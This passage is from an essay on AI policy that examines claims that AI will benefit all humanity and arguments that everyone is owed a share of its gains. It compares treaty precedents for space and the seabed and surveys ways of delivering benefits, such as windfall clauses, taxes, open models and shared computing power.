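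Leach found that participants in the hearings largely treated AI's benefits as a universal good, without asking whether a small group might collect most of them. Claims also became firmer as senators repeated them. Altman told the first hearing that his company's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at the second Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach gives examples like this but doesn't count how often they occurred, and gives two different totals for the witnesses, 21 and 16. The senators also held sessions on journalism and election deepfakes, so they did hear about some of the people who could lose from AI.

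*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The most relevant here is an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term and wrongly assume that they want the same thing. For example, OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at economically valuable work, but according to press reports, a 2023 agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A member of the public who read OpenAI's mission might have thought of new medicines rather than a profit threshold. The contract's focus on money is consistent with Lévesque's finding that financial interest tends to win.

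Another trap is "normalized exclusion", in which developers leave affected communities and outside experts out of decisions about what to build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one grand one, and involving more people in choosing them. They reject the idea that a better definition of AGI would be enough, partly because people value AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals.

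Yet they propose "the support and benefit of human beings" as the field's overall goal, if it must have one. They evidently think the aim of benefiting everyone is worth keeping and that AGI is a poor substitute for it.

Companies can answer that nobody can divide gains that don't exist yet. That is a fair objection to setting amounts in advance, but business partners routinely agree on shares before they know their profits. OpenAI did so in 2019 when it capped its first investors' returns, and it could have written a rule for everyone else at the same time.

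The AI Now Institute argued in part that AI models were shallow and that AGI was mostly marketing. This argument is much weaker now because models have improved so quickly since. But the institute's question about who benefits is more urgent if the companies are right about what AI will be able to do, because there will be more to share and whoever controls AI will have more power.

### Can a law put humans first and change nothing?

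*Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* (Blaszczyk, 2025) uses the term "nominal legal humanism" for rules that formally put people at the centre but do little for them. In American copyright law, for example, judges say that human authors come first, but publishers and other intermediaries usually get the money. Politicians can also attach humanist language to almost any policy. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI named "human flourishing" as a priority while cutting regulation.

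Blaszczyk makes the same complaint about the Council of Europe's convention, which exempts security work and unreleased systems, and about parts of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but an official who has to approve hundreds of an AI system's recommendations a day, with no practical way to check them, may end up approving them automatically, without any real control over the decisions.

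Courts do sometimes decide cases on human-centred wording. In 2025 a US appeals court refused copyright for an image because the applicant had named an AI system as its only author. Blaszczyk also concedes that lobbyists would not be trying to destroy these laws if the laws had no effect.

The AI Act's recent history supports both sides. Since Blaszczyk's article, the EU has gained powers to fine the developers of frontier models and has begun to question them. However, it has postponed the Act's rules on human oversight until at least December 2027. For now, the Act has the most force where it sets specific duties and has a regulator to enforce them.

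### What can be said for the universal promise?

Someone who accepts much of this criticism might still want companies to keep promising to benefit everyone, because a public promise gives outsiders a standard to judge them by. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) applies such a standard to individual models, asking whether each will benefit society as a whole or only bring gains such as cost savings to a small group. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the companies' own language to argue that if all of humanity has a stake in AI, there is a strong case for nationalising its development or moving it to an international institution like CERN. A company could reply that public ownership doesn't guarantee public benefit, but denying that everyone has a stake would be awkward.

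How useful such a standard is depends on its wording and on who can enforce it. OpenAI's charitable mission helped two attorneys general win concessions, but its current wording gives outsiders little to measure.

Universal language has also helped people whom the powerful had excluded. Schmitt himself acknowledged that people in the eighteenth century used the idea of humanity to attack aristocratic privilege. In 1791 the French writer Olympe de Gouges rewrote the Declaration of the Rights of Man to include women. British campaigners against slavery adopted the image of a kneeling African man with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" None of them was trying to cheat anyone, so Schmitt was wrong to say that "whoever" invokes humanity wants to cheat.

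But these campaigners were making demands of people with more power, whereas a company that promises to benefit humanity already has the power and is describing what it intends to give. The historical defence therefore helps a Kenyan farmer who quotes OpenAI's mission much more than it helps OpenAI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use universal language as the campaigners did, arguing that everyone is entitled to benefit from AI.

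Defenders can add that a speaker's motives do not make a claim false. A drug company wants to make money, but its drug may still work. This is a good reply when the claim is about what AI can do, since researchers can test whether a model helps them find new medicines. It is a poor reply when a company promises to share the gains, because nobody can test that promise in advance, and the company's motives are some of the best evidence of whether it will follow through.

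### Is a shared danger different from a shared benefit?

People also speak for humanity when they warn that AI could kill everyone. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue that these warnings look neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but that they draw attention and money away from harms people already suffer, such as discrimination by algorithms. They say the warnings also suit companies, which can appear responsible by funding research on distant risks that don't affect this year's profits. The AI Now Institute adds that such warnings make AI seem all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

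Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously. They mainly object to a calculation in which a tiny chance of extinction, multiplied by an enormous number of future people, outweighs anything that happens today. They are right to distrust it, but the risk of extinction matters even if we count only people now alive. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A chance of one in 10,000 still amounts to 800,000, more than malaria kills in a year. These probabilities are guesses, as Müller and Spielkamp emphasise, but they would have to be extremely small before the danger stopped mattering to people alive today.

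Another difference is that extinction would by definition affect everyone, whereas benefits have to be distributed. A new drug helps a patient in Malawi only if someone pays for it and a clinic stocks it. A warning about extinction can therefore truthfully refer to all of humanity, while a claim about benefits usually describes something that many people may never receive.

The two appeals can also lead to opposite policies, because promised benefits are a reason to let companies continue, while a shared danger can be a reason to stop them. The training cap that Scher and colleagues propose would end the race to build larger models, which seems inconsistent with the idea that concern about extinction doesn't threaten the industry's business model.

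The criticism applies again when a speaker moves from describing the danger to proposing a remedy. Accepting the argument that "AI could kill everyone, so a careful company should build it first" takes at least as much trust as accepting a promise of universal benefit. A remedy may also burden some people more than others. A cap on AI development would protect everyone from the same danger, but it could make some patients wait longer for a cure.

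Amodei's September essay proposed both kinds of remedy. Even a critic who distrusts Anthropic has good reason to support its call for independent evaluators, but can fairly ask why the leading companies should agree among themselves how fast to develop AI.

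## Is everyone owed a share of AI's benefits, and how could it be delivered?

In July 2026, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argued that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. AI companies usually describe the benefits of AI as something they hope to give the world. Gabriel's employer, Google DeepMind, is one of the companies that would owe people these benefits.

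Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin by comparing two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect the family business. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern three-point seat belt, and Volvo let other carmakers use the patent for free. Most people would probably admire Volvo and condemn the Chamberlens, but they might think only that Volvo was generous and the Chamberlens selfish. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh need to make the stronger case that the Chamberlens withheld something other people had a right to.

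The claim covers technologies that could transform many parts of life and do enormous good, which may well include advanced AI. It does not require equal shares, but the benefit must be material. A flood warning or a cash payment would count, but an app that someone cannot afford to run would not.

### Five arguments for a share

The first argument comes from human rights. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a limited idea of human rights, so under this argument a prosperous Norwegian whose basic needs are met is owed nothing. One objection is that governments owe these things, not AI companies. The reply is that when a government can't or won't provide them, the duty passes to whoever is able to help. This reply is persuasive for a company with a tool that would save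 lives cheaply, but less so for one with an ordinary chatbot. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people do not yet need AI for most of their human rights.

An argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, reaches further because it covers any kind of benefit and still applies once people have enough to live on. It holds that if someone can do a great deal of good with little sacrifice, they ought to do it. One objection is that AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small relative to the possible gains, but a cost can be small next to the world's gain and still bankrupt the company that pays it. They could answer the objection better by separating the cost of building a model from the cost of sharing it, since letting one more student use a finished model costs very little.

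The third argument concerns luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country, and no child chooses where to be born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this is unfair and that luckier people have a responsibility to reduce the unfairness. The argument applies worldwide and does not depend on anyone being desperately poor, though it is unclear what it offers people born in rich countries. Critics can reply that bad luck creates no duty for people who didn't cause it, or that rich countries should simply send money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that most of us treat fairness as a reason to act, and that rich countries are not sending enough money. They also think access to technology has an unusually large effect on whether a country becomes rich.

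Of the arguments for sharing AI's benefits, the one from shared knowledge fits best. Developers rely on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded universities and text that millions of people wrote. They also depend on people working today, from miners to teachers. AI companies actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell products made from it, so they are not covered by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that people who passively benefit from a public good owe nothing for it. The companies can fairly say that they already pay wages and taxes, though the Kenyan workers who labelled data for OpenAI might not consider that enough.

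It is harder to show that everyone contributed, because a small child or a fisher on a remote island may have added nothing to any model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to share the benefits with everyone. This is a good reason not to exclude the fisher, but it doesn't prove that the fisher earned a share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also mention another possible basis for sharing, that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common, including the minerals in AI chips, but people who reject common ownership will not accept it.

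Finally, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base an argument on the world economy. Trade and property rules shape people's lives everywhere, governments enforce them, and almost nobody can opt out. Many philosophers think such a system must be fair to the people who live under it. The main objection is that fellow citizens owe one another more than they owe foreigners. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the world economy fails even weaker standards of fairness, since hunger has stunted the growth of 150 million children. AI companies have gained from this economy and have the means to help. This argument supports the claims of people whom the system treats unjustly, and it would no longer apply if the economy were fair.

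None of the five shows on its own that every person has a claim on every advanced technology. Together they make a strong case that AI companies and rich states owe the world's poorest people something substantial. The case that they owe well-off people anything is much weaker, and rests mostly on beneficence and shared knowledge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that "something significant is owed to all" but do not say how much. The amount depends, among other things, on people's needs, the size of the gains and whether governments are doing their part.

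### A claim to benefit is not a claim to a say

If Google gave every person on earth a free and reliable medical adviser, it could satisfy everyone's claim to a share of AI's benefits without letting anyone outside the company decide anything. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably also have a right to help govern advanced technology, but that right needs a separate argument.

A share of AI's benefits and a say in its development are separate claims, and meeting one does not satisfy the other. Giving a Kenyan farmer free crop advice does not entitle a company to expose the farmer to a catastrophe, and a government's seat at a UN meeting does not provide its citizens with medical treatment. In practice, though, people with no say may receive something of little use to them, like the Nigerian health tool that ordered too many laboratory tests. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore want developers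 to design new applications together with people whom the market has served badly.

### The case against a universal share

Someone who builds a useful thing through skill and effort seems to deserve the rewards, and Article 27 also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than others, and reject only an exclusive right to benefit. They point out that a property right places a duty on everyone else not to use the thing, and that it is hard to explain how one person's work could create such a duty for the whole world. This is a good reply to someone defending a patent, but it has less force against a company that keeps a model on its own servers, because the company can keep others out without relying on their restraint.

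A second objection is that sharing returns could discourage investment and leave less to share. Suppose an AI project costs $10 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of success. To break even on average, investors need a success to return at least $100 billion. If they had to give away half of any return, they would need $200 billion, and some useful projects would never start. But if they only had to give away half of whatever exceeded $200 billion, a project that would return $150 billion would be unaffected. The objection is therefore much stronger against sharing all profits than against sharing only exceptionally large ones.

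Governments also have special duties to their own citizens, who pay their taxes, obey their laws and can vote them out. American taxpayers funded some of the research behind today's AI, so they could reasonably ask to benefit first. Other governments already act on this idea. Canada's public computing fund is meant to keep the intellectual property and economic value from AI discoveries in the country, according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026).

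A government can put its citizens first and still give foreigners something. Parents may feed their own children before a neighbour's, but few people would let them withhold spare medicine from the neighbour's dying child. The duty to compatriots is still probably the hardest objection to overcome politically, because foreigners can't vote for the parliament that would have to share the money.

### What earlier treaties promised all of humanity

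Governments have made a similar promise about space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty (United Nations, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*) describes the exploration and use of space as "the province of all mankind", to be carried out for the benefit of all countries. But it leaves every state free to use space and has no rule for sharing the proceeds, so a satellite company owes nothing under the treaty to a country without satellites. This may help explain why so many states have joined. Secure World Foundation (2025) counts 116 parties.

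The 1979 Moon Agreement went further by making the Moon and its resources the common heritage of humankind under Article 11 (Azevedo, 2024, *Regulating Space Resource Activities in a Fair and Equitable Manner*). Its parties also committed to setting up a system for sharing benefits once mining was about to become feasible. The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists only 17 parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024. At a UN meeting on space law this year, the American delegate said that no further binding agreements were necessary (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*).

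#### The deep seabed

The most developed promise covers the ocean floor beyond national waters, where lumps of rock called nodules contain valuable metals. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made these minerals the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds fairly, with particular regard for developing countries.

Several rich countries, including the United States, Britain and West Germany, refused to sign. They objected to limits on production, to their lack of control, and to a requirement that mining companies make technology available to the Authority's own mining enterprise and to developing countries. A 1994 agreement removed the production limits and the technology requirement. Under it, the largest contributors to the Authority's budget also got seats on a Finance Committee that drafts the sharing rules.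 Most rich countries then joined, but the United States still has not.

Nobody appears to have received any mining proceeds so far, because there are no royalties without mining. In February, Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against deep-sea mining, reported that the Authority had never approved a commercial mining contract. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, but more than 40 governments oppose mining for now, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

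The International Seabed Authority also has no agreed way to divide the money. Lodge (2022), then its secretary-general, still listed "What is a benefit?" and "What is 'mankind as a whole'?" among the key questions in a presentation. The Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future* describes three rival formulas for paying states and a proposed Common Heritage Fund that would spend the money on ocean knowledge and skills instead. A fund makes some sense, since royalties of $1 billion a year would come to about 12 cents a person. Members were still debating the subject on 29 July 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a study by Bombaka and Tippet for Greenpeace, concludes that the current proposals would give developing countries almost nothing.

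The United States has begun to license seabed mining under its own law. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that although the United States never joined the convention, customary law obliges it to prevent pollution and assess the environmental impact beforehand. These duties are separate from the agreement on who gets the minerals. If Mathlouthi is right, a country can escape a duty to share more easily than a duty to avoid harm.

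#### What the comparison shows for AI

The seabed's history suggests that agreeing to share wealth before it exists does not guarantee that it will be shared. The countries with the money and technology stayed out of the agreement until they got better terms, and the United States is now bypassing the International Seabed Authority. An AI agreement would face the same problem, since the United States has most of the computing power.

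The lack of payments is weaker evidence, because seabed mining has never become a commercial industry and the Authority has had nothing to distribute. AI companies, by contrast, already earn tens of billions of dollars. AI is also easier to share than seabed nodules in one respect, because a company can let another person use a model without taking it from anyone else.

The biggest difference between AI models and seabed nodules is that companies make the models and own them under national law, whereas nobody had made or owned the nodules when states declared them common heritage. Calling a model common heritage would not give others a claim on it unless its owner or the owner's government agreed.

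Article 82 of the Law of the Sea convention is a less famous but closer precedent. It requires a coastal state that extracts oil from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles out to pay a share to the international community, even though the state has the exclusive right to that oil. The state pays nothing for the first five years of production, which gives the producer time to recover its costs. It then pays 1% of the value of production in the sixth year, rising to 7% by the twelfth. States that accepted this rule agreed that a state can own a resource and still owe others part of the proceeds. However, only states that have ratified the convention can receive the money, and the International Seabed Authority was still working out how to distribute it.

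### Six ways to deliver a share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing money, access to AI systems and the resources needed to build them. The main methods differ most in who controls them.

| Method | Who pays | Who receives | Who decides | What governments or companies have tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies with enormous profits | Whomever the clause names | The company in advance, then perhaps a trust | OpenAI's former cap on investors' profits |
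| Taxes or public funds | Taxpayers, including AI companies | People or governments that qualify for aid | Parliaments, then aid agencies or a fund's board | Foreign aid and global health funds |
| Free or subsidised access | The company, its paying customers or a government | People who can get online | Mostly the company | Free chatbots and some regional pricing |
| Open models | The developer | Anyone with suitable hardware and skills | The developer, who can't reverse the decision | Many American and Chinese open-weight models |
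| Shared computing power | Governments, donors or cloud companies | Researchers and local developers | Whoever runs the machines | Public supercomputers, mostly in rich countries |
| Benefits for states that accept safety rules | Leading AI states | States that comply | The leading states or a treaty body | Help with civilian nuclear technology |

#### A windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any profits so high that they could not earn them without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by promising, so it should be easier to persuade.

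The donation could rise in bands, like income tax. The bands below are invented.

| Part of annual profit | Share donated | Donation on a profit of $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | 0% | $0 |
| $100 billion to $500 billion | 10% | $40 billion |
| $500 billion to $1 trillion | 25% | $125 billion |
| Above $1 trillion | 50% | $100 billion |
| **Total** | **22% of the profit** | **$265 billion** |

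Divided equally among everyone alive, $265 billion is about $33 each. If it went only to the poorest tenth of humanity, who live on less than about $3 a day, each person would get around $330, or at least 30% of a year's income. A company with a profit of $150 billion would donate $5 billion, and one with a profit of $90 billion would donate nothing.

A company could also avoid the clause by keeping its reported profit low, for instance by spending everything on new data centres. Anthropic, which reported an operating loss for the first nine months of 2026, would owe nothing. Shareholders might argue that the directors had no right to give so much away. And if the clause were not legally binding, a company would be most tempted to drop it when payments came due.

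OpenAI came closest to trying the idea. It once capped investors' profits, and any returns above the cap were to go to its nonprofit. It has since removed the cap, and the nonprofit now has a stake in the company instead.

#### Taxes and public funds

A government can tax a company whether or not the company has made a promise. *Democratising AI* (2023) reports a concern that taxes may not be enough if a few AI companies collect monopoly profits. But a legislature can raise a tax rate, and it has more power over a monopolist than a voluntary pledge does. The main weakness of taxation is that the money goes to the country that collects it.

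Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent. The UN's target is for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it in 2023. If AI added $1 trillion a year to American income and the United States gave 0.7% of that abroad, the rest of the world would receive $7 billion a year, less than a dollar a person.

A multilateral fund could pool contributions from companies and governments, as Gavi does for vaccines. The UN's planned Global Fund for AI might become one if it attracts contributions. Dennis and colleagues also describe a version in which a public body buys shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends internationally. No one would have to define a windfall, and the public would gain as the companies grew but lose money if the shares fell.

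#### Access, open models and computing power

Companies already give away a lot of AI, and prices have fallen quickly, so Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that markets will spread the benefits without help. But in early 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, and no leading developer charged less in poorer places. That August, OpenAI introduced a plan in India for less than $5 a month. Charging less in poorer places can benefit a company by attracting customers, so it requires less altruism than most ways of sharing AI's benefits, but it does little for people who are offline.

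Publishing a model's weights most resembles Volvo's decision to open its seat belt patent to other carmakers. The developer can't later raise the price or cut off the people who use the model. But a model, unlike a seat belt, can help someone plan a cyberattack, and the developer can't take the weights back.

Shared computing power would help countries build AI as well as use it. Economic Security Project's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes governments investing in cloud computing, datasets and models to suit national goals, which usually means the investments serve their own researchers. An international pool modelled on CERN could give some of its computing time to developers from poorer countries. Those countries would also need data and engineers. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there.

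*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled sharing of computing power, algorithms and data with developing countries. Its models include the technology-transfer provisions in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which require rich countries to offer their companies incentives to transfer technology to the poorest ones. This requirement is considerably weaker than the duty rich countries removed from the Law of the Sea in 1994, so it may be about as much as they would accept.

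#### Benefits in return for safety

Leading AI states could offer chips, models or money to countries that accept common safety rules. A precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised help with civilian nuclear technology to members without nuclear weapons. Unlike most of the other methods, this one gives donors a selfish reason to share.

Sharing AI's benefits could ease an AI race or intensify it. A country that expects a share of the winner's gains has less to fear from losing, so it may take fewer risks. But if the leader shares the technology itself, a country that was far behind may decide it now has a chance of winning. Money or finished medical tools would therefore be safer to share than chips or training methods.

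Recipients have reasons for caution too. A country that plans its health service around foreign AI is vulnerable if the supplier withdraws it, and the supplier could threaten to do so to win UN votes or access to minerals. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) stresses that rivalry between the United States and China already strongly influences how AI's benefits spread.

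Sharing AI's benefits only with countries that sign a treaty conflicts with the claim that everyone has a right to benefit. If a patient in Sudan is entitled to a share, they do not lose it because their government refused to sign. The leading states could partly avoid this conflict by offering medical tools and disaster warnings to everyone and reserving advanced chips and the strongest models for countries that accept the rules. Governments that want to build their own AI would still have a reason to join.
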